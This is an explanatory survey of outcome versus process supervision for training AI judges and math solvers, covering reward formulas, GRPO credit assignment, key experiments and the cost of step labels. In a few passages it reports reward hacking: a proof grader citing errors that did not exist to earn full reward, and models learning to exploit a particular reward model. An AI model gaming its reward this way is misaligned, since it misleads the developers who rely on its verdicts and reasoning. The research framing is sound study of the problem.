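# Outcome and process supervision for multi-step AI judgments

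## What is outcome supervision, and what is process supervision?

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly use them as judges, which examine a claim, an answer or another model's work and return a verdict (correct or incorrect, supported or refuted, response A or response B). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use these verdicts to compare models, select training data and set the rewards for training further models.

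An AI judge usually makes a hard judgment in several steps, writing out intermediate reasoning and sometimes consulting documents before it gives a verdict. Outcome supervision bases the training signal only on the final verdict, while process supervision bases it on the intermediate steps. The two signals can disagree because a judge sometimes reaches the right verdict through false reasoning, or reasons carefully without reaching it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, using school arithmetic. The terms have since spread well beyond mathematics.

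A constructed example from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated fact-checkers, illustrates the difference. The claim is "The founder of Acme was born in France". Establishing it requires all three of these passages: Mira founded Acme; Mira was born in Alder; Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder is easy to miss because the only content word it shares with the claim is "France". The judge may answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Given all three passages, the right answer is "supported".

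A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its thoughts, actions, observations and final verdict. A rollout is a trajectory sampled from a model, usually during training.

### The two rewards

The outcome reward compares two labels. In the notation of Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, it is

$$R_{\text{out}}(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[c = c^{*}]$$

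where τ is the trajectory, c is the judge's verdict and c* is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. Hong and colleagues describe training on this reward as the dominant approach for language-model judges.

Outcome supervision is appealing because nobody has to read the reasoning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges that read a request with two responses, write out their reasoning and name the better response. The team used 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses and knew in advance which response in each pair was better. For ordinary chat requests, a model wrote a distorted version of the request, and its answer to that version served as the worse response. For mathematics problems, the worse response was one that did not reach the known answer. The judge received a reward of 1 for naming the better response and 0 otherwise.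 To stop it from favouring whichever response came first, the team added a stricter reward, given only if the judge chose correctly with the responses in both orders. This is still outcome supervision, because the reward depends only on whether both verdicts are right, regardless of how the judge reached them.

The process reward adds up scores for the steps. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

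$$R_{\text{proc}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where T is the number of steps and r_t is the score of step t, given the task and the steps up to that point. The scores often come from step labels, which mark whether a single step is valid or useful. Labelling conventions differ. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had human labellers mark each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators only for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before that mistake counts as correct and every step from it onward as incorrect.

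A process score can be a product instead of a sum. Lightman and colleagues multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so one step that is probably wrong gives the whole solution a low score. Under either rule, a person or an automated system must label every step instead of one result, which is why *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes process supervision as far more costly.

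Developers often train a separate model to supply the scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an outcome reward model (ORM) as one that scores a whole response and a process reward model (PRM) as one that scores each step. The two categories overlap. Formally, an ORM is a trivial PRM that treats the entire trajectory as a single step, according to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025). The ORM of Uesato and colleagues also produces a score after every step. It is outcome-supervised because the label for each score indicates whether the final answer was correct, whereas the labels for their PRM indicate whether the steps so far are correct.

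*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes process supervision as revealing a reward for each step, and outcome supervision as revealing only the total for the trajectory. This treats the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, but a verdict reward of 1 or 0 need not behave like one, as the Acme claim shows.

### Four attempts at one claim

Suppose a judge is given the three passages and makes four attempts. Each sound step before the first mistake scores 1. The first mistake and every step after it score 0, following the convention of Uesato and colleagues. The verdict itself gets no step score.

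| Attempt | Steps the judge writes | Verdict | Outcome reward | Step scores | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound steps, right verdict | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is in France. | supported | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| B: flawed step, right verdict | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Lyon. Lyon is in France. | supported | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C: flawed step, wrong verdict | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is in Germany. | refuted | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
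| D: sound steps, stops early | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. | not enough information | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |

In attempt B, the judge wrote that Mira was born in Lyon, although the passage gives her birthplace as Alder. The verdict is still correct because Lyon is also in France, so B gets the same outcome reward as A but the lowest process reward. Uesato and colleagues measure cases like B with trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one incorrect step.

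Attempt D is hard for both methods to score correctly. Its verdict is wrong, even though it contains no false statement and "not enough information" is a fair reading of the two passages the judge used. D gets the same outcome reward and the same process total as C, which misplaced a city. If the trainer multiplies the step scores instead of adding them, D gets a perfect 1, the same as A. Whether process supervision should penalize D depends on whether the labeller treats the decision to stop as a separate step, which labelling individual statements as true or false doesn't settle.

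### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning turns these numbers into changes in the model. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness in the tokens it picks. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of unsuccessful attempts less so. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace this whole family of methods back to one objective, the expected reward

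$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and p_θ for the probability it gives to each trajectory.

Raw rewards are a poor guide to how large an update should be. A score of 0.6, in Bista's illustration, may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for an easy piece of arithmetic. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout or a step did than expected. Shen and colleagues give the standard definition for an action a taken in a situation s:

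$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V is the average return the model obtains from that situation, and Q is the average return if it starts with that action. The advantage multiplies the update to each token. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its likelihood unchanged, as *DRACO* (2026) explains.

Estimating V is the expensive part. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem, 64 per question in the original work, and measures each against the rest:

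$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where R_i is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Every token in rollout i receives the same A_i. GRPO also contains safeguards that limit how far the model can move, but they leave this shared advantage as it is.

The four Acme attempts, treated as one group, have outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The false statement "Mira was born in Lyon" gets the same +1 as the correct steps of attempt A. The true statement that she was born in Alder gets +1 in A but −1 in both C and D. On balance, this group pushes the judge towards Lyon and away from Alder.

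Sampling the same claim more times would not necessarily fix this. As long as the judge sometimes reaches the wrong verdict after "Alder" and never does after "Lyon", the false step earns more verdict reward on average. The correction has to come from other claims, on which an invented birthplace leads to the wrong verdict.

The size of each advantage depends on the group's results. If only A had succeeded, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, giving A an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in the group succeed. If all four attempts had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the group would provide no learning signal.

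*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that if only the final output earns a reward, with no discount for delay, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. GRPO can therefore compare rollouts with one another but not the tokens within a rollout. *TACO* (2026) describes how this affects models that call software tools. Training reinforces a useless call whenever the trajectory ends correctly, and penalizes a correct call whenever a later one spoils the answer. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

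*DeepSeekMath* also defines a version of GRPO that uses process rewards. It normalizes all the step scores in the group together and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. The eleven step scores in the Acme group have a mean of about 0.73 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a sound step's score becomes +0.61 and a flawed step's becomes −1.63. The tokens of "Mira was born in Lyon" now receive −3.27, while those in the two steps of attempt D receive +1.22 and +0.61, even though its verdict is wrong.

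Process supervision assigns credit more accurately, but still imperfectly. B's opening step, that Mira founded Acme, is true, but it gets −2.65 because its score includes the penalties for later steps. The verdict's tokens get no reward or penalty unless the developer also scores the verdict as a step.

### Training a solver and training a judge

The literature uses the same terms for two different models, a solver that works out a problem and a judge that assesses another's solution. Lightman and colleagues keep their solver fixed and do not try to improve it by reinforcement learning. By outcome and process supervision they mean the labels that train the reward model, which is a judge, although the steps being labeled are the solver's. The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained write their own reasoning, so a process reward for them would have to grade the judge's steps. A label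 on the sentence "Mira was born in Lyon" is therefore feedback on whichever model wrote it, whether the solver while working out the problem or the judge while checking the solution.

In both cases, verdict labels are easy to collect but leave the reasoning unchecked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in a model that grades mathematical proofs. The developers first rewarded the grader for matching experts' scores. On a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by predicting the correct low score while citing errors that did not exist. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers intended. The developers then trained a second model to check whether the cited errors were real and justified the score, and used its assessments to train the grader.

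In a controlled study with synthetic data, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a reasoning judge was effective only if its training included access to the internal reasoning of a stronger, "gold-standard" judge. This supports process supervision only indirectly, because the judge learned from another model's reasoning rather than from marks on its own steps.

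Hong and colleagues studied subjective tasks, such as deciding which of two chat replies is more helpful, where the verdict depends heavily on the criteria the judge picks. A reward based only on the verdict gives no separate credit to the words that name those criteria. They trained judges on annotators' written reasons for their preferences, which provides a training signal at every token. These judges beat outcome-trained ones by 2 to 9 percentage points on the subjective categories tested. On objective categories such as mathematics and code, outcome training remained competitive.

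Much of the evidence on choosing between outcome and process supervision comes from models that solve math problems and the reward models that grade them. It applies to other judges partly by analogy.

### Reading a file and looking things up

The four attempts above assumed that the judge had all three passages to hand. You and colleagues call this the fixed-context setting and define it as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

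where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context that somebody supplies with it, J is the judge and ŷ its verdict. For the Acme claim, x is the claim and C is the file of passages. If the file holds only the first two, and the judge does not happen to know where Alder is, then "not enough information" is the best verdict available and better reasoning cannot improve on it.

According to the survey, files can lack two kinds of evidence. One is a state of the world that the text does not record, such as whether a piece of code runs. The other is a fact found in neither the context nor the model's own knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

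A judge that can look things up needs a longer definition. You and colleagues write it as a loop that ends in a verdict. Each round begins with the choice of an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The state s_t summarizes what the judge has done and found so far, beginning with the claim itself. The policy π is the judge's rule for choosing its next action a_t, such as a search for the country in which Alder lies. The action brings back an observation:

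$$o_t = \Omega(a_t)$$

Ω stands for whatever answers the action, and o_t is here the passage about Alder. The function u then adds the observation to the state:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When the checking ends, at step T, the function g produces the verdict from the final state:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

T may be fixed or may depend on what the judge finds. The definition requires at least one check to obtain evidence, verify something specific or reassess a judgment in light of another check, so asking several models for an overall score and counting votes does not qualify.

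A task is interactive when the model's own actions determine what evidence it sees. Such a task requires evidence gathering (choosing what to look at and when to stop) and evidence use (drawing the right conclusion from what the model has seen).

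## What did the first comparisons on mathematics show?

Two papers, from 2022 and 2023, made the first careful comparisons of outcome and process supervision, and they seem to contradict each other. Newer models have long surpassed the scores they reported, and the usual way of training a reasoning model has changed. But researchers still cite them as evidence, and the reasons for the apparent contradiction matter for training judges today.

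### Grade-school word problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that all have whole-number answers. Every solver started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

The most outcome-based solver began with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team trained it on the ones that ended in the right number. They ran this cycle five times and kept the best model. The most process-based solver learned to imitate the full written solutions that come with the dataset. The team counts this as process supervision because those solutions show every step.

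They also trained an ORM and a PRM to choose among a solver's 96 attempts at test time. They had only 9,856 human step labels, from 1,560 solutions, to train the PRM, so they started it from the ORM's trained parameters.

Final-answer error is the share of test problems that a solver gets wrong. To estimate trace error (flawed steps behind a right answer), annotators checked 200 right answers from each system. One solver trained on final answers was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It correctly answered 12, but its reason for doubling was that "there are 2 days in a day".

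| Training of the solver | Method of choosing the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | majority vote | 41.5% | – |
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Written solutions, then final answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Prompt only | ORM | 27.8% | – |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
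| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Written solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the solver trained on final answers had an answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of the solver trained on written solutions. It needed only one to four tokens of labelling per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. However, its reasoning was worse, with a trace error of 19.8% against 11.4%. Using an ORM to choose the answer improved both solvers, but the one trained on final answers still had a higher trace error (12.4% against 4.4%).

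The trace figures are noisy because annotators often disagreed. If an error counts only when both annotators marked it, the majority-vote figures fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one annotator's mark is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The solver trained on final answers does worse under both rules, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Low trace error did not always require human step labels. When the team rewarded the prompted solver with the ORM's scores instead of checking its final answers, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They attribute this to the ORM having become, in effect, a rough PRM. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect this happened because a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that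 the result may be peculiar to mathematics, where false steps seldom lead to the right answer.

The solver with sounder reasoning also abstained more accurately. When the system could decline the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the solver trained on written solutions, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM, but only threefold for the solver trained on final answers.

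### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems, and collected far more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers gave labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

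Most of the solutions the researchers sent for labelling had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM). The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so human labels were likely to be useful for training it. In the main phase of collection, only 13% of the solutions were correct, but 74% of the individual steps were.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) by best-of-N selection. A fixed solver writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time and the ORM 72.4%. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On one trigonometry problem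 that the solver got right about once in a thousand attempts, the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

The PRM also outperformed the ORM, 72.9% to 63.8%, on science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the solver's initial training data.

This was not a clean comparison, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and its automatic labels counted a right answer as correct even when the reasoning was wrong. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM stood in for the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three sorts of label:

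- whether the final answer was right;
- whether the large PRM accepted every step;
- the large PRM's mark for each step, up to the first error.

Step marks gave the best results at every dataset size. The single label based on all the steps came next, ahead of checking the final answer. This suggests that process supervision helps both by rejecting correct answers reached through faulty steps and by showing where a solution went wrong. The labels came from a model, though, so the experiment shows what consistent step labels can do, but we can't infer from it how well a new team of annotators would perform.

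Lightman and colleagues used the same setup to test active learning, which means deliberately choosing which examples to label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the wrong answers it rated most convincing, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They estimate that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labelling solutions at random. Retraining the selecting model during collection should have helped further, but it was unstable and brought no gain.

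### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The two papers' results are most comparable when the reward model chooses among attempts by one fixed solver. In that setting, replacing the ORM with the PRM cut final-answer error by only 0.7 percentage points in the 2022 experiments, and the PRM led by 5.8 points in 2023.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of supervision, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which fits the 2022 result, and process supervision did better as the data grew. The gap in the 2022 result was probably also smaller because Uesato and colleagues started their PRM as a copy of the ORM and had few labels to train it further.

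Problem difficulty is a weaker explanation, because the PRM led at all five difficulty levels of MATH, including the easiest. Difficulty might be expected to matter because most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so learning that a solution failed gives a reward model little information, and learning where it failed should give it more. The more capable base model is not essential either, because step labels also helped small models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power.

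The papers also differ in how they used reward models. The finding that outcome feedback is nearly as good for answers comes mostly from training solvers, and Lightman and colleagues never trained their solver on a reward model's scores. When Uesato and colleagues did, final-answer error was 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM, so the PRM had no advantage. The amount of supervision can therefore explain the disagreement about selecting answers, but neither paper shows whether a PRM trained on hundreds of thousands of labels is a good reward for training a solver.

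### The turn to checkable answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which used outcome supervision at a much larger scale. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, learned mathematics, coding and logic by GRPO. It was rewarded for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against test cases. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

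The finished model, R1, averaged 97.3% per attempt on the 500 MATH problems used in 2023. The best method that year reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem. Much of the improvement came from a stronger base model, so it doesn't measure the effect of outcome supervision alone.

DeepSeek had also tried PRMs, and it lists the trial among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

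- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct: automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up costs computing power and complicates the process.

The developers still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had measured. They concluded that in large-scale training, the benefit was small relative to the extra computation. They reported no scores for the trial and cautioned that a failed attempt does not mean the approach cannot work.

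The third objection applies to any learned reward, including an ORM. DeepSeek used no learned reward model of either kind for reasoning tasks. It did use one to reward helpfulness in general conversation, and there it saw reward hacking, as the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. By contrast, learned rewards beat direct checks of the answer in the 2022 experiments, but those involved only five rounds of training, which gave the solver much less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

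Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on answers that a program can check, has since become the standard way to train reasoning models. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that most such training still rewards only the outcome.

### Where step rewards survive in mathematics

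Recent methods still use step rewards, but they tend to give priority to the final answer. *VeriGate* uses step rewards only when checking answers gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If some sampled solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, training proceeds as usual. If all are wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and the method turns the scores into token advantages much as the process version of GRPO does. Such failures are common. A 7-billion-parameter model failed on every attempt at 41.7% of the MATH training problems, and at 39.3% after a full pass of ordinary GRPO.

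The improvement in accuracy was modest. *VeriGate* reports relative gains averaging about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. Mean accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50% on AIME, amounts to one more problem solved out of thirty.

The stronger evidence comes from training without the gate. When the PRM's combined score replaced the answer check entirely, the smaller model solved only 14.2% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 39.8% under ordinary GRPO. On a set of hard problems, solutions from this kind of training averaged 0.51 under the PRM used as the reward but only 0.03 under a different PRM, so the model had learned to score well under one particular PRM. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MATH fell by less than one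 point, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use step scores on every problem but limit what a wrong answer can earn from them. Their advantage for solution i is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i$$

where the first term is the usual outcome advantage, λ sets the weight of the step scores, and S̃ is the solution's overall PRM score. For a wrong answer, they first subtract the average PRM score of all the wrong answers in the group. In one of their examples, a model had to maximize an expression in four variables. It assumed without justification that all four were equal, and arrived neatly at 3/4 instead of about 0.81. The PRM gave this solution 0.736. The average wrong answer scored 0.643, so the bonus shrank to 0.093.

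With this correction, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the 500 MATH problems, averaged over ten runs. Outcome-only training reached 69.7% with twice as many rollouts per problem.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that also rewards good reasoning, but only when the finished program is correct. *VeriGate*, by contrast, applies a process reward to complete failures.

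One recent comparison favours step rewards on their own. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in the dataset's written solutions, with a penalty for excessive length. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with this reward, compared with 53.8% when trained with a reward for the answer alone.

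The effect on reasoning is less clear. Only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions had valid reasoning, against 40% for the outcome-trained model, although the abstract says process rewards led to more valid steps. A reward weighted 90% on process and 10% on outcome raised the share to 60%, with 61.1% accuracy. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, but they suggest that a model can match a reference solution's calculations without reasoning soundly.

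### A rule for choosing, and how it has held up

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. If a user or a program can quickly confirm an answer, a low rate of wrong answers may be all that matters. If people need to rely on the reasoning, as a student does, checking only the final answer is an incomplete measure of success.

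The shift to outcome rewards in 2025 fit the rule. These rewards succeeded first in mathematics and programming, where programs can check results, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its methods of checking answers do not extend well to open-ended writing. The rule also fits the use of process supervision for proofs, which have no final number to compare. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs in ordinary language on step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

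But even a reliable and complete measure gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard problem fails. The results from *VeriGate* suggest that step feedback can help in such cases, even though the answer check is sound. The rule covers only the quality of the measure, while training also depends on how often the measure distinguishes one attempt from another.

The rule favours process feedback more strongly for a judge than for a solver. A solver is unlikely to guess a whole-number answer, but a judge choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" at random is right half the time. Agreement with the known verdict therefore reliably shows whether the judge's verdict is right, but it is a poor measure of the reasoning behind it. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome training to encourage sound reasoning more strongly in mathematics than in other fields.

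The second half of the rule assumes that good step feedback is available, and DeepSeek's trial suggests that it often is not. A learned PRM can misjudge steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using one brings back, at the step level, the opportunities for gaming that checkable answers had removed, and proposes checking steps with a program instead. That works when a program can test the step, but a person or a model has to read a passage to label whether it supports a claim about a founder's birthplace.

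## Why are step labels costly, and how good are the cheap ones?

DeepSeek gave up on process reward models partly because human step labels do not scale and automatic ones may be poor. Other groups have measured both problems, mostly in mathematics. Human labels cost more than the number of steps alone would suggest, and the quality of cheap labels depends heavily on how they are made.

### What a human label costs

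Labeling every step takes a lot of work, most obviously because a solution can have many steps. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split solutions from two small models at every blank line and counted nearly ten steps per solution. For open models that reason at length before answering, the count exceeded 150, with only about 30 tokens in each step.

Splitting solutions into steps at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces, leaving two fragments that are hard to judge alone. Xiong and colleagues therefore wrote rules for which text belongs in the same step, had a larger model divide correct solutions by those rules, and trained their solvers to mark their own steps in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 9.9 steps per solution to 6.8, with no loss of accuracy.

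Labelling steps also requires expertise. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, in which human experts marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. The annotators knew mathematics at doctoral level and had to pass an examination, but they still hesitated over competition problems they were unsure how to solve, which made their work slower and less accurate. The team therefore gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had withheld from their labellers.

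Experts also disagree. Three of them read each ProcessBench solution, and the team added up to two more readers if needed to get three matching answers. It discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three readers agreed. When a solution contained an error, the first three readers agreed on its location 66.7% of the time for grade-school problems and 47.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. They agreed that a solution was sound much more often, 95.9% and 80.1% of the time respectively. If most of the discarded solutions went to all five readers, the published figures imply between five and six expert readings for every usable label.

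The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar test set for science and logic, used three annotators with bachelor's degrees for each solution and discarded about 15% of the data.

Some disagreement over step labels comes from how an error is defined. Suppose a solver calculates x = 2 when the right value is 3, and then does valid algebra with the 2. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of the later steps as debatable, so they ask labelers to mark only the first error. Uesato and colleagues count every later step as incorrect. Either rule makes labels more consistent, but a trainer still can't tell from the labels which later steps were done competently.

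Finally, step labels can become less useful when the model being judged changes. PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, contains labels for solutions written by GPT-4. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Math-Shepherd* that a reward model trained on PRM800K was worse at choosing among open-source models' solutions than one trained on their own automatic labels. They attribute this partly to the difference between GPT-4 and the open-source models, though their dataset was also four times larger.

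Their own reward model also became less useful as the solver improved. On the 500 MATH problems, it chose better answers than majority voting before they trained the solver further (37.3% correct against 35.1%), but worse ones afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). They suspect the reward model was too weak to supervise the improved solver. A team that keeps improving its solver may therefore have to keep collecting new labels.

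### Labelling by repeated attempts

Monte Carlo labelling avoids human readers by using the final answer, which is cheap to check. The method in *Math-Shepherd* works as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model's solution to it, divided into steps.
2. Give a model, called the completer, the problem and the solution up to the end of step i, and have it finish the solution N times.
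3. Compare each of the N final answers with the known one.
4. Score step i by the results, then do the same for every other step.

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{i,j} = a^{*}]$$

where a_{i,j} is the answer that continuation j reaches from step i, and a* is the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. If three out of eight continuations are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

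Labeling each step with eight continuations takes 80 extra generations for a ten-step solution, while outcome supervision takes one answer check. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if each one brings the solution to ten steps in total, the 80 together contain about as much text as 36 full solutions.

Labelling steps by sampling continuations takes a lot of computing. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per step on solutions to 40,000 problems. Labelling with their 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, nearly three times as long as training the judge on those labels. At the same rate, a solution with 150 steps would need 2,400 continuations. Xiong and colleagues left long-reasoning models out of their experiments for lack of resources.

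Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own marks on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More continuations made the labels less accurate, which they attribute to false positives.

### Why a good prospect is not a correct step

Suppose a step contains a mistake that the completer repairs one time in ten. The step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, and the chance of that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Now suppose a sound step comes just before a difficult passage that the completer gets through one time in ten. With eight continuations, the sound step has a 43% chance of a hard label of 0. Continuations succeed equally often from both steps, so running more of them cannot distinguish the two.

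*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a confusion between two kinds of model. A PRM should indicate whether the current step is correct, but Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from that step, which is the quantity Q in the definition of advantage.

For a judge, the bias can be worse. In the Acme example, the false step about Lyon would get a perfect soft label because the verdict still comes out right. The true step about Alder would score lower if some continuations placed Alder in Germany. If a judge guesses between two verdicts after a false step, at least one of eight continuations will be right 99.6% of the time, so hard labels would mark almost every step as correct.

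One remedy is to compare the success rate before and after a step. The ordinary hard label gives the same mark to a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and a step that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Xiong and colleagues tried labels that also depend on the change. With these labels, a correct step before a difficult passage loses less credit, because the success rate was already low before the step. But an incorrect step that happens to raise the success rate still gets a good mark.

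### A controlled comparison of label sources

To compare label sources, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The score there combines two rates:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything scores zero. The overall score is the mean over four sets of problems, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (Omni-MATH).

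The last column gives accuracy when the PRM picks one of eight solutions by a fixed solver, averaged over seven mathematics tests.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
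| A stronger model, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best overall score with the fewest examples. Monte Carlo labels did well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as expected from the bias. A right final answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is harder. Among solutions with a right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a flawed step in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH.

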